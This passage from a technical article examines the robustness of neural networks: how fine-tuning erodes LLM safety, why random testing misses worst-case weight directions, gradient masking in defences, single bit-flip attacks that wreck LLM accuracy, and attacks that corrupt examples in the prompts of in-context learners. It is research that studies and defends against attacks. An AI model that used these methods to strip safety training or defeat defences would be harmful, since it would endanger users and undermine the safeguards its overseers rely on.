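plus an error of order t³. Initial orthogonality removes the first term from the sensitive directions, but curvature coupling leaves part of the second, so movement in those directions grows as t². The safety loss depends on the square of that movement and therefore grows as t⁴. If γ is the size of the coupling, weighted by the curvature in F, the loss is about γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. The paper's headline formula has an extra factor for the curvature, but its formal definition of γ already includes this.

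A model with two weights, p and q, both starting at zero, shows the effect. Let the safety loss be ½q² and the fine-tuning loss be

½(p − 1)² + ½(q − p + p²)².

Only q affects safety, and at the start, training changes only p. Once p has changed, the second term increases q. Early in training, p is about t and q is about t²/2, so the safety loss is about t⁴/8.

### Does the safety loss have to follow?

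Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable" within a small region around the original model. Their discussion goes further, calling it an intrinsic property of gradient-based fine-tuning. The two-weight example satisfies all three conditions, but its training ends at p = 1 and q = 0, where the safety loss is zero. During training, q rises to about 0.16 at t = 1.6 and then falls. The fourth-power formula predicts a safety loss of 0.82 at that time, while the actual loss is 0.013. The theorem covers training only up to some time t0, whose value the paper does not give.

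The proof also has a gap inside the small region. It subtracts an error of order t³ from a term of order t⁴, and when t is small the error can be larger than the term. This can change the result. If the safety loss in the example were ½(q − p²/2)², its slopes and curvatures at the start would be the same, but q and p²/2 would grow together early in training, and the safety loss would grow no faster than t⁶. The sensitive direction turns as the weights move, and here the turning cancels the coupling. An appendix to the paper allows for turning, but the fourth-power law then holds only if the coupling outweighs the turning.

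The experiments support parts of the theory. To test low-rank sensitivity, Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that its eigenvalues, which measure curvature in its main directions, fell off steeply. Some of this concentration comes from the method, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 100 safety prompts with 100 science questions. The largest eigenvalues accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for safety and 27% for science.

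Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. They used full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, for some models and LoRA, which trains only a small low-rank addition to each weight matrix, for others. An AI judge then scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table shows some of the scores.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full |
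|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 instructions chosen for harmful-looking gradients | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The paper states that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but two of the LoRA runs on LLaMA left the score essentially unchanged.

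An "overlap score" applies the formula Δ′FΔ to the weight changes that fine-tuning produced. With full fine-tuning, it mostly separated the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. The exception was the set of 100 selected instructions, which did great damage to LLaMA without a clearly higher score. With LoRA, the scores did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but their calculation needs the weights of an already fine-tuned model. They did not measure γ, which they say would take too much compute, or track the safety loss over training time, so the fourth-power law is untested.

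Guo and colleagues found some evidence that avoiding a direct conflict with safety at the start of fine-tuning is not enough to keep a model safe. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless examples chosen because their gradients conflicted least with safety. The share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely still rose from 6% to 53%, compared with 76% after training on random examples.

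Their other results show how quickly measurements at the starting point stop holding. In a version of the model with extra safety training, 100 harmless examples raised the largest safety curvature in one part of the final layer by a factor of 11.2, while the curvature in the middle layers continued to fall. For the original model, increasing the number of examples from 100 to 5,000 raised the rate of unsafe answers from 2.4% to 44.8% with LoRA, but lowered it from 75.4% to 71.2% with full fine-tuning. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate back to 0%. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) similarly reports that the loss on harmful content keeps its overall shape after fine-tuning, and uses this to restore refusals.

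Training settings matter too. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, challenge the belief that fine-tuning inevitably harms safety. By adjusting the learning rate, batch size and related settings, they reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% while keeping the model similarly useful. Training on 15,000 examples from another harmless dataset, ORCA, produced no unsafe answers. They counted unsafe answers by searching for refusal phrases, which can misclassify some answers. The continuous model of training has no batches or separate steps, so it cannot explain effects that depend on batch or step size. Evidence on training time is mixed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that one earlier study found slightly less harmful behaviour after five passes through the data than after one, while another found that it generally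 increased with more passes.

Springer and colleagues also argue that curvature defeats defences that keep updates out of a fixed set of sensitive directions. Their main theorem doesn't show this, because it describes training without such a defence. If every update, not just the first, has no component in those directions, the weights never move along them, however strong the coupling. The defence can still fail if the sensitive directions turn, or if it protects the wrong ones, and the right ones are hard to choose. *AsFT* takes the difference between the weights of an aligned model and an unaligned one as its reference direction. Safety was preserved when the weights moved along this direction, but degraded quickly when they moved at right angles to it.

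Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, tested a fixed defence on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B. They rewrote its weight matrices in new coordinates based on the model's activations on safety data, and froze the 10% of coefficients to which the safety loss was most sensitive. After ordinary fine-tuning, four kinds of attack succeeded 53.8% of the time on average. Freezing 10% of the original weights lowered the average success rate to 34.0%, and freezing 10% of the new coefficients lowered it to 14.7%.

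## Why can a test miss the worst direction?

A test covers only the directions the tester tries, just as a defence that freezes a fixed set of directions protects only the ones its designers chose. In a network with a billion weights, random trials almost never come close to the most harmful direction, and a gradient-based search can fail even when the network is easy to break.

### Random directions and the worst one

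Let g be the gradient of one output with respect to n weights. The slope along a direction v of length one is g · v, and its largest value is |g|, when v points along g. Now draw v at random, with every direction equally likely. The squared entries of v add up to one, so each is 1/n on average. The product of two different entries is zero on average, because each entry is as likely to be negative as positive. Squaring g · v and averaging therefore leaves only the squared entries:

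average of (g · v)² = |g|² / n.

The slope in a random direction is typically about |g|/√n, where |g| is the slope in the worst direction and n is the number of weights. With a billion weights, √n is about 31,600, so the typical slope is about 1/31,600 of the worst one.

Testing more random directions barely helps. The steepest of a million would be only about five times as steep as a typical one, and about 1/6,300 as steep as the worst direction. The chance that a random direction is even half as steep as the worst is less than 1 in 10^60,000,000.

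Random directions can also understate the worst curvature. The average of v′Hv over random directions is the sum of the eigenvalues of the Hessian H divided by n. If 100 eigenvalues are 1 and the rest are 0 in a billion-dimensional weight space, the average curvature is one ten-millionth of the worst. Negative eigenvalues can bring the average closer to zero by cancelling positive ones.

Real networks resemble this example. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) summarises experiments in which almost all the eigenvalues were near zero and a few were far larger. Gradients were concentrated in the directions with large eigenvalues, so training can move the weights in sensitive directions that tests of random directions miss.

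Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, edited Pythia-410M, a small language model, by weakening one direction in the matrices that write to its internal state. When they derived the direction from the target words, the log-probability of those words fell by 3.8 to 4.1, making each word roughly 45 to 60 times less likely. Random edits of the same size changed the log-probability by only 0.02 to 0.03 on average. The ratio between these effects is far smaller than √n for 410 million weights, but the two are not directly comparable, because the random edits had the same restricted form as the chosen one. The chosen direction was also not necessarily the worst. In one group of control directions, the average drop was at most 0.15, but single draws reached 1.0.

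*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared random and worst directions in larger models by counting the tasks a model still completed. The researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B and checked whether it still responded safely to harmful requests. They concluded, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of random directions left the safety score unchanged. They then used gradients to search for the worst direction, keeping the same length. Even the smallest step they tried in that direction destroyed the capabilities they measured.

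The two results are compatible. Noise of 0.01 per weight moves a list of 7 billion weights by a total distance of about 840, but as long as the linear estimate holds, it typically changes an output only as much as a step of 0.01 along the gradient would. The confidence figure also requires only 44 successful random trials in a row, because 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 1%.

Chen and colleagues also convert tolerance of random noise into a guarantee that covers every direction, but only over a tiny distance. The guarantee applies to a version of the model that adds fresh noise to its weights. If the noise is 0.003 per weight and the average safety score is 90%, the average stays above 50% for any weight change of length up to about 0.004. The noise itself has a length of about 250, roughly 65,000 times the guaranteed distance.

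### Searching for the worst direction

For one input and one wrong answer, the steepest direction is the gradient of the logit difference, which takes one backward pass to compute. The tester has to repeat this for every wrong answer, because the one with the closest logit may not be the one that the smallest weight change can reach. Suppose the right answer's logit is 6 above B's and 8 above C's, and the steepest slopes of these differences are 3 and 8. By linear estimate, the model switches to B after a weight change of length 2, but to C after a change of length 1.

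If the tester wants the direction that moves all the outputs most at once, the answer is the one that the Jacobian J stretches most. The stretch factor is J's largest singular value. Power iteration finds it without writing out the whole table:

1. Start with a random direction v of length one.
2. Compute Jv with a forward run, then multiply the result by the transpose of J with a backward run.
3. Scale the new vector to length one and repeat.

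Each round multiplies the part of v along each of J's main directions by the square of that direction's singular value, so v gradually turns toward the direction with the largest one. In a billion dimensions, a random start has only about 1/31,600 of its length along this worst direction. If the largest singular value is twice each of the others, every round quadruples the part of v along the worst direction relative to the rest, and ten rounds are enough to align v almost perfectly. If it is only 1% larger, the worst direction needs more than 500 rounds to outweigh the rest, but the other directions are then nearly as harmful. The stretch measured after any number of rounds is never more than the true maximum, so stopping early can make the network look less sensitive than it is.

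The same method finds the greatest curvature (in absolute value) if each round multiplies v by the Hessian instead. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) used a related but more efficient method, the Lanczos method, on language models with up to 100 billion weights. It estimated each product by calculating the gradient at two nearby points and subtracting. On a 32-billion-weight model, a product took 22 seconds with eight processors. The paper also found that a common shortcut, which ignores curvature between blocks of weights, could have errors as large as the curvature itself and point in the wrong direction. A tester who searches one layer at a time can therefore miss a combined change to several layers.

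Finite differences can also hide curvature. Granziol and Juarev prove that the three-run estimate of curvature from the loss equals a weighted average of the curvature along the segment, with the most weight at the centre. A long step can therefore smooth away a narrow region of high curvature. Their gradient version works best with longer steps at lower precision. The best step is about 0.1 with 16-bit numbers, compared with 0.001 to 0.01 with 32-bit numbers.

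These methods find the worst direction at one point. To look for the worst change within a stated distance, testers use projected gradient ascent, the method behind the PGD attacks on images. The search takes a step that raises the chance of failure, moves back to the nearest permitted point if that step went too far, and recalculates the gradient. Testers repeat the search from several random starting points.

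The two-weight network shows why the steps and restarts matter. At x = 1 and weights (1, 2), its output is 2. Suppose the attacker can move the weights a total distance of 1.5 and succeeds if the output exceeds 6. The steepest slope at the start is √5, so the linear estimate of the highest reachable output is 5.35, and the network looks safe. But the slope increases as the weights move, and a search that recalculates the gradient at each step reaches 6.38. However, about 11% of random starting points within the limit have a negative w1. The ReLU returns 0 there, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves. A tester who ran only one search from such a point would report that the attack had failed.

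Any failure found within the threat model refutes the claim of robustness, however the tester found it, but a failed search doesn't support the claim, because another search might succeed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry between attackers, who need only one method that works, and defenders, who must show that none does. More searching can therefore only lower an estimate of robustness or leave it unchanged, and a lower bound on robustness requires a certificate.

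### Gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers, all accepted at one 2018 machine-learning conference and said to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven of them depended on gradient masking, which had made standard attacks fail. With adapted attacks, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the attack limits specified for each defence. The six completely broken defences classified at most 9% of the attacked images correctly. The defences masked gradients in three ways.

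A test can miss the worst direction when its gradients are missing or wrong. Some defences process the input with a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding. To get around this, the tester can run the step normally in the forward direction but use a smooth substitute when calculating the gradient. If the step barely changes the input, the substitute can leave the input unchanged.

**Random gradients.** Other defences randomly alter the input or network on each run, so the gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the gradient on the next. Averaging the gradient over many runs corrects this.

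**Vanishing or exploding gradients.** A defence that processes the input in a long loop behaves like a very deep network, whose gradients can become too small or too large to use. Athalye and colleagues rewrote the input in terms of other variables for which the gradients remained usable.

Adversarial training, one of the two remaining defences, still classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its partial resistance did not come from hiding the gradient.

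A score can suffer from masking even if it doesn't run an attack. CLEVER, introduced in 2018, estimates how far an input can move before the network's answer changes. It calculates gradients at random points near the input, statistically estimates the steepest slope in the region, and divides the logit difference by that slope. The full gradient gives the steepest direction at each sampled point, but the sample can leave out the points where the network is steep.

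Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, demonstrated this with a staircase function that rounds each input to the nearest step above. Adding it to a vulnerable network barely changes the network's answers, but the slope becomes zero almost everywhere, and CLEVER treats the network as constant. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with short, steep ramps. If the ramps take up one thousandth of each step, the slope is 1,000 on the ramps and 0 elsewhere, but 200 random samples would all miss the ramps 82% of the time. Goodfellow therefore cautioned that CLEVER's estimate of a bound is not itself a bound, and added that rounding inside a computer can produce the same effect without warning.

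CLEVER's developers replied that they had designed it for people who know how their own network works. In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used the first remedy above, calculating gradients as if the rounding step were absent. They tested an image classifier with and without two kinds of masking. Masking no longer raised the average score for the most likely wrong answer, which was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 with fewer colour levels and 0.115 with compressed images.

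The reply deals with masking that the tester knows about, but it does not answer Goodfellow's main objection. In the two-weight network, let failure mean that the output drops by 1. If we use the exact steepest slope in the surrounding region, CLEVER's formula guarantees that no weight change shorter than 0.38 can cause failure. A second formula by Weng and colleagues, which uses the slope at the start and the greatest curvature nearby, raises this to 0.41. Both guarantees hold, because the true distance to failure is 0.48. In a large network, CLEVER has to estimate these maximum values from samples, and if the estimates are too low, the "safe" distance can be longer than the true one.

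Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking, which a tester can also look for when searching over weight changes:

- A single-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to gradients works better than one that uses them.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient search missed.
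- A much larger limit does not make the attack succeed more often.

A saturated attention head, for example, may show the third sign, because a search can stall there even with no distance limit. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that these signs do not cover every case, so their absence does not prove that the gradients are reliable. Their warning mainly concerns defences that add random noise to the network.

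The problem continued after 2018. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), a later evaluation broke all 13 defences it examined, which were published between 2018 and 2020. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes a similar pattern in defences that protect private training data, where altered gradients can hide vulnerable directions from one search method without removing them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent language model defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had reported rates near zero.

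### Bit errors as a measured case

Errors in computer memory are a demanding test of derivatives. An error in one weight changes the model along a single axis of weight space, and the change can be far too large for the linear estimate to be accurate. For example, a common format stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, multiplied by a scale. An error in one of the number's eight bits changes it by between 1 and 128, depending on the bit.

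In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) introduced random bit errors into OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights. At an error rate of 3 in 10,000 bits, most of the 500 trials left the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, close to normal. In 26 trials it rose above 100, which they counted as catastrophic, and in the worst it reached 6,442. A tester who ran only 20 trials at the same error rate would see no catastrophic failure about a third of the time.

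Each trial changed roughly 200,000 bits, judging by the model's size, but when Liu and Chen examined some of the catastrophic trials, they found single errors that reproduced the collapse. The affected weights all multiplied the same unusually large internal value, about 6, while its neighbours were usually between −0.2 and 0.2. A weight's effect on its layer is the weight times the value it multiplies, so the same error changes the layer's output about 30 times as much there as it would with a neighbouring value of 0.2.

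Their defence reparameterises the models to spread such large values over many dimensions without changing what the models compute, apart from rounding. In 1,000-trial tests with random errors, none of the protected models failed catastrophically.

Random trials also undersample small but sensitive groups of weights. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) compared random errors in different parts of six image classifiers. Errors in a typical group of biases changed the squared logits 65 to 12,000 times as much as errors in a typical group of ordinary weights. Biases make up a small share of a network, so a tester who samples bits uniformly from the whole file will rarely test one. Sampling each group separately avoids this.

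Deliberately chosen errors are much more damaging. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) studied seven language models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion weights. The 16-bit versions scored between 53% and 77% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and changing one chosen bit lowered their accuracy to 0%. Random guessing would score 25%. The changed weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so an extreme value was not the cause. In 8-bit versions, with stricter limits on which weights could change, one bit was enough in 11 of 14 tests.

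One of these models, Qwen3-14B, has about 14.8 billion weights, or 237 billion bits in the 16-bit version. The researchers found 40 bits that could each push its MMLU score below chance if flipped. A random bit flip would hit one of these about once in six billion attempts. The model may have other critical bits that the search did not consider, but random testing would still be a poor way to find these 40.

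#### Do gradients predict the damage?

The gradient is a useful but unreliable guide to which bit errors matter. Guo and colleagues tested the 100 bits that a gradient-based score ranked highest for each 16-bit model. Depending on the model and task, between 7 and 62 of them individually pushed accuracy below chance, but many of the others did much less damage.

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested individual bits more systematically in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*. They took the top 64 candidates from each of five published search methods and flipped one bit at a time, restoring the original weights after each test. The table shows the results for a well-known gradient-based method. Accuracy losses are relative, so a fall from 60% to 30% is a 50% loss.

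| Model | Bits that cost at least a tenth of accuracy | Bits that cost at least half |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 of 64 | 3 of 64 |
| Mistral-7B | 45 of 64 | 44 of 64 |

Llama-2-7B lost at least a tenth of its accuracy with each of the 64 candidates from one method, and 61 of them raised its perplexity above 1,000. A tester who used only the gradient-based method might still conclude that single errors do little harm. On Gemma-2-2B, only the gradient-based method found candidates that reduced accuracy by that much. It found five, while the other four methods found none among their 256 candidates, so a tester who left it out would have passed Gemma.

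A test can also miss damage because of the type of question it uses. Llama-2-7B originally scored 47.1% on the multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. An error that reduced it to guessing would therefore remove only 47% of its accuracy, less than the half needed to count. This may be why 63 of the 64 damaging bits found by the second method each caused less than a 50% loss. When Wang and colleagues changed the same bits in models that combine Llama with image processing, all 64 at least halved accuracy on open questions, where guessing rarely helps.

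### Training for tolerance to weight noise

Some developers train networks to tolerate errors in their weights. One reason is analog hardware, which uses less energy than digital chips but stores weights imprecisely. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg et al., 2026) compared two ways of training such networks, using two measures of sharpness. Average-direction sharpness is the rise in the loss after random weight changes, and ascent-direction sharpness is the rise after a step along the gradient.

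Close to the starting point, the two measures depend on different derivatives. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each weight, the upward and downward slopes cancel on average, and average-direction sharpness is about

½σ² · (sum of the eigenvalues of H).

For a step of length ρ along the gradient g, ascent-direction sharpness is about

ρ|g| + ½ρ² · (curvature along g).

Random-noise training adds noise to the weights at each step and calculates the update from the noisy weights, which favours low average-direction sharpness. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) steps up the gradient instead, which favours low ascent-direction sharpness. Jacobson and colleagues tested both methods on an image classifier with 100 classes. They scaled the noise to the largest weights in each part of the network, so shrinking or enlarging the weights could not change the result. The table shows the percentage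 of images classified correctly, using the best training strength for each noise level. "Ramped" means the training strength started at zero and grew.

| Training | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.2 | 72.0 | 56.2 | 47.1 |
| Random noise | 77.7 | 76.3 | 71.0 | 61.4 |
| SAM | 79.1 | 76.8 | 66.5 | 53.6 |
| Random noise, ramped | 78.3 | 77.0 | 72.4 | 65.3 |
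| SAM, ramped | 79.5 | 77.1 | 68.1 | 60.2 |

SAM did worse than random-noise training when the test noise was large, but better when it was small, even though SAM never trained on random noise. Random-noise training worked best with more noise in training than in the test, for instance 0.08 in training for 0.07 in the test. A network trained with less noise than in the test never did better than one trained at the test level.

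Jacobson and colleagues attribute SAM's weakness under large noise to its effect on training. Long steps up the gradient quickly move the network into flat regions, where the gradients are small and training stalls before the loss gets low enough. With the longest steps they tried, the network classified 72.3% of images correctly without noise, compared with 79.3% after ordinary training. Starting with small steps and lengthening them later reduced the problem. In simulations of two types of analog memory, SAM likewise did better on the more precise type, and random-noise training did better on the less precise one.

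These tests measured tolerance to random errors, not to an attacker who chooses the worst change. SAM trains against a harmful direction, but it takes only a single step in the direction that most steeply raises the average loss on a batch. An attacker may need only one input to fail and can search for longer. Chen and colleagues trained a 127-million-weight version of GPT-2 with random weight noise. It tolerated noise better and lost less of its earlier ability after ordinary fine-tuning than models trained with the standard method or with SAM, but the comparison did not search for the worst direction either. Wu and colleagues found that small random weight changes in training barely helped against attacked images, which is a reason for caution.

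## Are networks with a known algorithm robust to attack?

When researchers know which algorithm a network has learned, they can often derive its weak points algebraically instead of searching for them. They have done this mostly for small networks trained on mathematical tasks. These networks are accurate on ordinary inputs, so they are well suited to testing whether learning a correct general procedure also protects a network from attack.

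### One gradient step and one bad label

In the in-context regression tasks of Anwar and colleagues, each worked example in the prompt pairs an input x_i, a list of 20 numbers, with a label y_i = w · x_i. The list w is hidden and changes from prompt to prompt. The transformer must predict the label of a new input, x_query. The entries of w and of the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, so labels typically have a size of about √20, or 4.5.

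The simplest of these transformers has one attention layer and no softmax. It starts from the guess that w is zero and takes one gradient step on the squared error, which gives the estimate (y_1x_1 + … + y_Mx_M)/M for M examples. It also applies a preconditioner, a matrix G that training sets and that reshapes the step. With x′ for x written as a row, its prediction is

(y_1·x_1′Gx_query + … + y_M·x_M′Gx_query) / M.

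Suppose an attacker replaces one example with the pair (x_adv, y_adv). The derivative of the prediction with respect to the new label is

x_adv′Gx_query / M.

If M is 40 and the product x_adv′Gx_query is 4, the derivative is only 0.1, but raising the label by 1,000 still moves the prediction by 100. The prediction is exactly linear in each label, so the linear estimate is correct for a change of any size. The attack works because nothing limits the label. If a filter rejected labels outside the range from −10 to 10, changing this one could move the prediction by at most 2.

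The attacker can also change the example's input, and this change can often be less conspicuous. Moving the prediction by 6, a typical distance between two unrelated answers, requires changing the label by 60, about 13 times the size of an ordinary label. If G is the identity matrix and the label and query have typical sizes, the steepest slope of the prediction with respect to x_adv is about 0.5, so an input change of length 12 is enough. This is less than three times the length of an ordinary input.

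Both attacks appear in Anwar and colleagues' proof that replacing any one example can force any output (their Theorem 4.1). The attacker can draw x_adv at random from the usual distribution and solve for the label, or pick any nonzero label and solve for the input, so either the input or the label can always look normal. The theorem holds at every stage of training with probability one, meaning that it can fail only through coincidences of probability zero, such as a product being exactly zero. It assumes that the attacker knows G, the query and the rest of the prompt.

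Derivatives with respect to the weights would not have revealed this weakness. The prediction is proportional to G, so raising every entry of G by 1% raises a prediction of 2 to 2.02. The slope along any other direction B is the same sum as before with B in place of G, and on a clean prompt that sum contains only the clean labels. A prompt can act like a temporary change to the weights, but the slope would become large only if the tester put the attacker's label into the prompt.

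Anwar and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the algorithm, which can't detect and discard outliers. A more accurate algorithm isn't necessarily more robust. Ordinary least squares, the standard method for linear regression, has the same flaw. It recovers w exactly from 40 clean examples, which one gradient step usually can't do, but its prediction is also linear in the labels.

### Larger transformers

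Least squares is also one of the few cases where an attack search can be checked against a known answer, since changing a single label can force any prediction. But when Anwar and colleagues attacked it with a gradient search of 1,000 steps and a learning rate of 0.01, changing a single label was much less successful than changing a single input.

The slope can explain the failure. For a typical example in this setting, the least-squares prediction also changes by about 0.1 per unit of label. At that slope, plain gradient descent on the squared error with these settings would close only 18% of the gap to the attacker's target, compared with more than 99% at a slope of 0.5. A tester who trusted the search would have concluded that least squares tolerates a bad label fairly well.

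The same caution applies to the results on standard transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, for which no formula is available. Anwar and colleagues attacked eight-layer models with gradient searches and averaged the results across 1,000 prompts and three training runs. Changing the input of one example brought the prediction very close to the target. Attacks on labels generally had to change several examples, but that may be due to the search as much as to the model.

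Adversarial training made the models considerably more robust. Anwar and colleagues trained some models on attacked prompts from the start, for 500,000 steps, and others on clean prompts for 500,000 steps and then on attacked prompts for another 100,000. The two methods worked about equally well. Models trained against changes to three examples also resisted changes to seven, particularly when the attacks changed inputs. Training against label attacks lowered accuracy on clean prompts somewhat, while training against input attacks lowered it very little.

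These gains are encouraging because designing regression methods that withstand corrupted data is a hard problem in statistics. However, they were measured only against attacks found by gradient search, and each attack used in training had only five gradient steps. Nobody has worked out what procedure the hardened models use or shown that it rejects every bad example.

Longer prompts improved robustness only if the attacker could change a fixed number of examples. If the attacker could change a fixed share of them, robustness stayed about the same. The formula for the one-layer network gives the same pattern. Doubling M halves the influence of each example, so an attacker who controls twice as many examples has the same total influence as before.

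#### Does the description survive the attack?

Earlier researchers had concluded that GPT-2-style transformers solve these problems by least squares, because the two give similar predictions on ordinary prompts. If they use the same algorithm, an attack on one should have the same effect on the other. Anwar and colleagues found that the predictions diverged as the attacker's target became less like a normal answer. Attacks built against least squares had a similar effect on some transformers. Attacks built against transformers transferred less well to least squares, which suggests that the transformers have weaknesses that least squares lacks.

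Attacks calculated from the one-step formula moved the prediction almost exactly to the target on one-layer linear transformers trained in the ordinary way. On GPT-2-style models of every depth tested, they disrupted the prediction but did not bring it to the target. Attacks transferred well between separately trained GPT-2-style models with three or six layers, but poorly between larger ones.

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that poor transfer does not show how the models differ internally. The models may run different algorithms, or the same algorithm with different settings. Either possibility is a problem for a robustness test. A description that fits a network on ordinary inputs may not fit on the inputs an attacker would choose, so a robustness proof for least squares would not apply to a transformer that only resembles it.

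### Other attackers, other answers

Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding layers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, found that depth helps against a weaker attacker, who may add only true statements to the prompt. For example, GPT-2 normally completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis", but it answers "basketball" if the prompt first repeats enough times that Nadal is not good at basketball. This took two repetitions for the 12-layer version, eight for the 24-layer version and 11 for the 36-layer version. The deeper versions are also wider, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of depth from that of width.

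The paper's theory does isolate the effect of depth. Its linear transformers start from a memorised rule and take one gradient step per layer on the examples in the prompt. The attacker repeats an example that is as close as possible to the query, on the boundary between two classes, but has the opposite label. Li and colleagues prove that deeper models, which take more and smaller steps, are harder to mislead.

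Several small steps can do less damage than one large step. Suppose the memorised rule gives the query a score of 2, where a positive score is correct, and the attacker's examples have the label −1. One large step on the squared error might lower the score by 3, to −1, which is wrong. If the model instead takes three steps, each a third as large, the first lowers the score to 1. The rule now fits the attacker's examples exactly, so the later steps change nothing and the answer stays correct. This protection depends on the label being −1. If the attacker could use a label of −1,000, fitting the examples would itself make the answer wrong, which may be why depth did not help against the attacks of Anwar and colleagues.

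A third kind of attacker leaves the examples alone and changes the query by a limited distance. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that adversarial training can produce the best possible defence against this attacker on a family of classification tasks. In each task, the inputs of the two classes are normally distributed around opposite means, μ and −μ, with the same covariance Σ. The best rule adds up the features with the weights

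(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix and τ is a number that is zero without an attack and grows with the distance the attacker may move the query.

For example, suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. They are equally informative, and without an attack the best weights are (1, 10). But an attacker who can move the query by 0.12 can reverse the sign of the second feature's mean. The best weights against this attacker are about (0.92, 1), which rely much less on the second feature. They reduce the error rate on attacked queries from 29% to 18%, but raise it on clean queries from 8% to 14%.

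Kumano shows that a sufficiently deep linear transformer, adversarially trained on enough tasks, approaches the best robust rule on new tasks after seeing only clean examples of them. Ordinary training leads to the first kind of rule, even with unlimited data, whenever the features that carry the signal differ in variance. Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with softmax on image classes not seen in training. The table gives the percentage of images they classified correctly.

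| Training | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, attacked | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4 | 27.6 | 78.0 | 23.8 |
| Adversarial | 67.0 | 52.8 | 74.6 | 62.4 |

Even the best possible robust rule fails on 18% of attacked queries in the two-feature example, because the classes overlap too much for any rule to do better. The theorem also does not cover corrupted examples. In the simplest family of transformers that Kumano analyses, the output is linear in the labels of the examples, so an attacker who could set a label to any number could again force any output.

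### Modular addition

An attacker has far fewer options against a network that does modular addition. With numbers from 0 to 58, there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs to add, and a tester can run them all. If the network gets every pair right, an attacker who can only choose the two numbers cannot make it fail. Any attack would have to change the network's internal values or its weights.

In the usual procedure, which *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/59 for each frequency k, stored as a cosine and a sine. The network combines these values for a and b to get the cosine and sine for a + b. It then gives each possible answer c the score

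cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59),

added up over the frequencies it uses. Each term equals 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for all others. The number of frequencies makes no difference to which answer wins, but it greatly affects the margin.

| Frequencies | Score of the right answer | Best score of a wrong answer | Lead as a share of the right answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.6% |
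| 3, 17 and 44 | 3 | 1.94 | 35% |
| All 29 | 29 | −0.5 | 102% |

With a single frequency of 1, neighbouring answers are 6.1 degrees apart, so an attacker who rotates the angle by just over 3 degrees changes the answer. The derivative of the right answer's lead over its neighbour correctly predicts this threshold, but the derivative of the right answer's score does not, because it is zero at the peak of a cosine. With the three frequencies in the table, the attacker has to rotate several angles at once, by about 45 degrees in total (the square root of the sum of the squared rotations).

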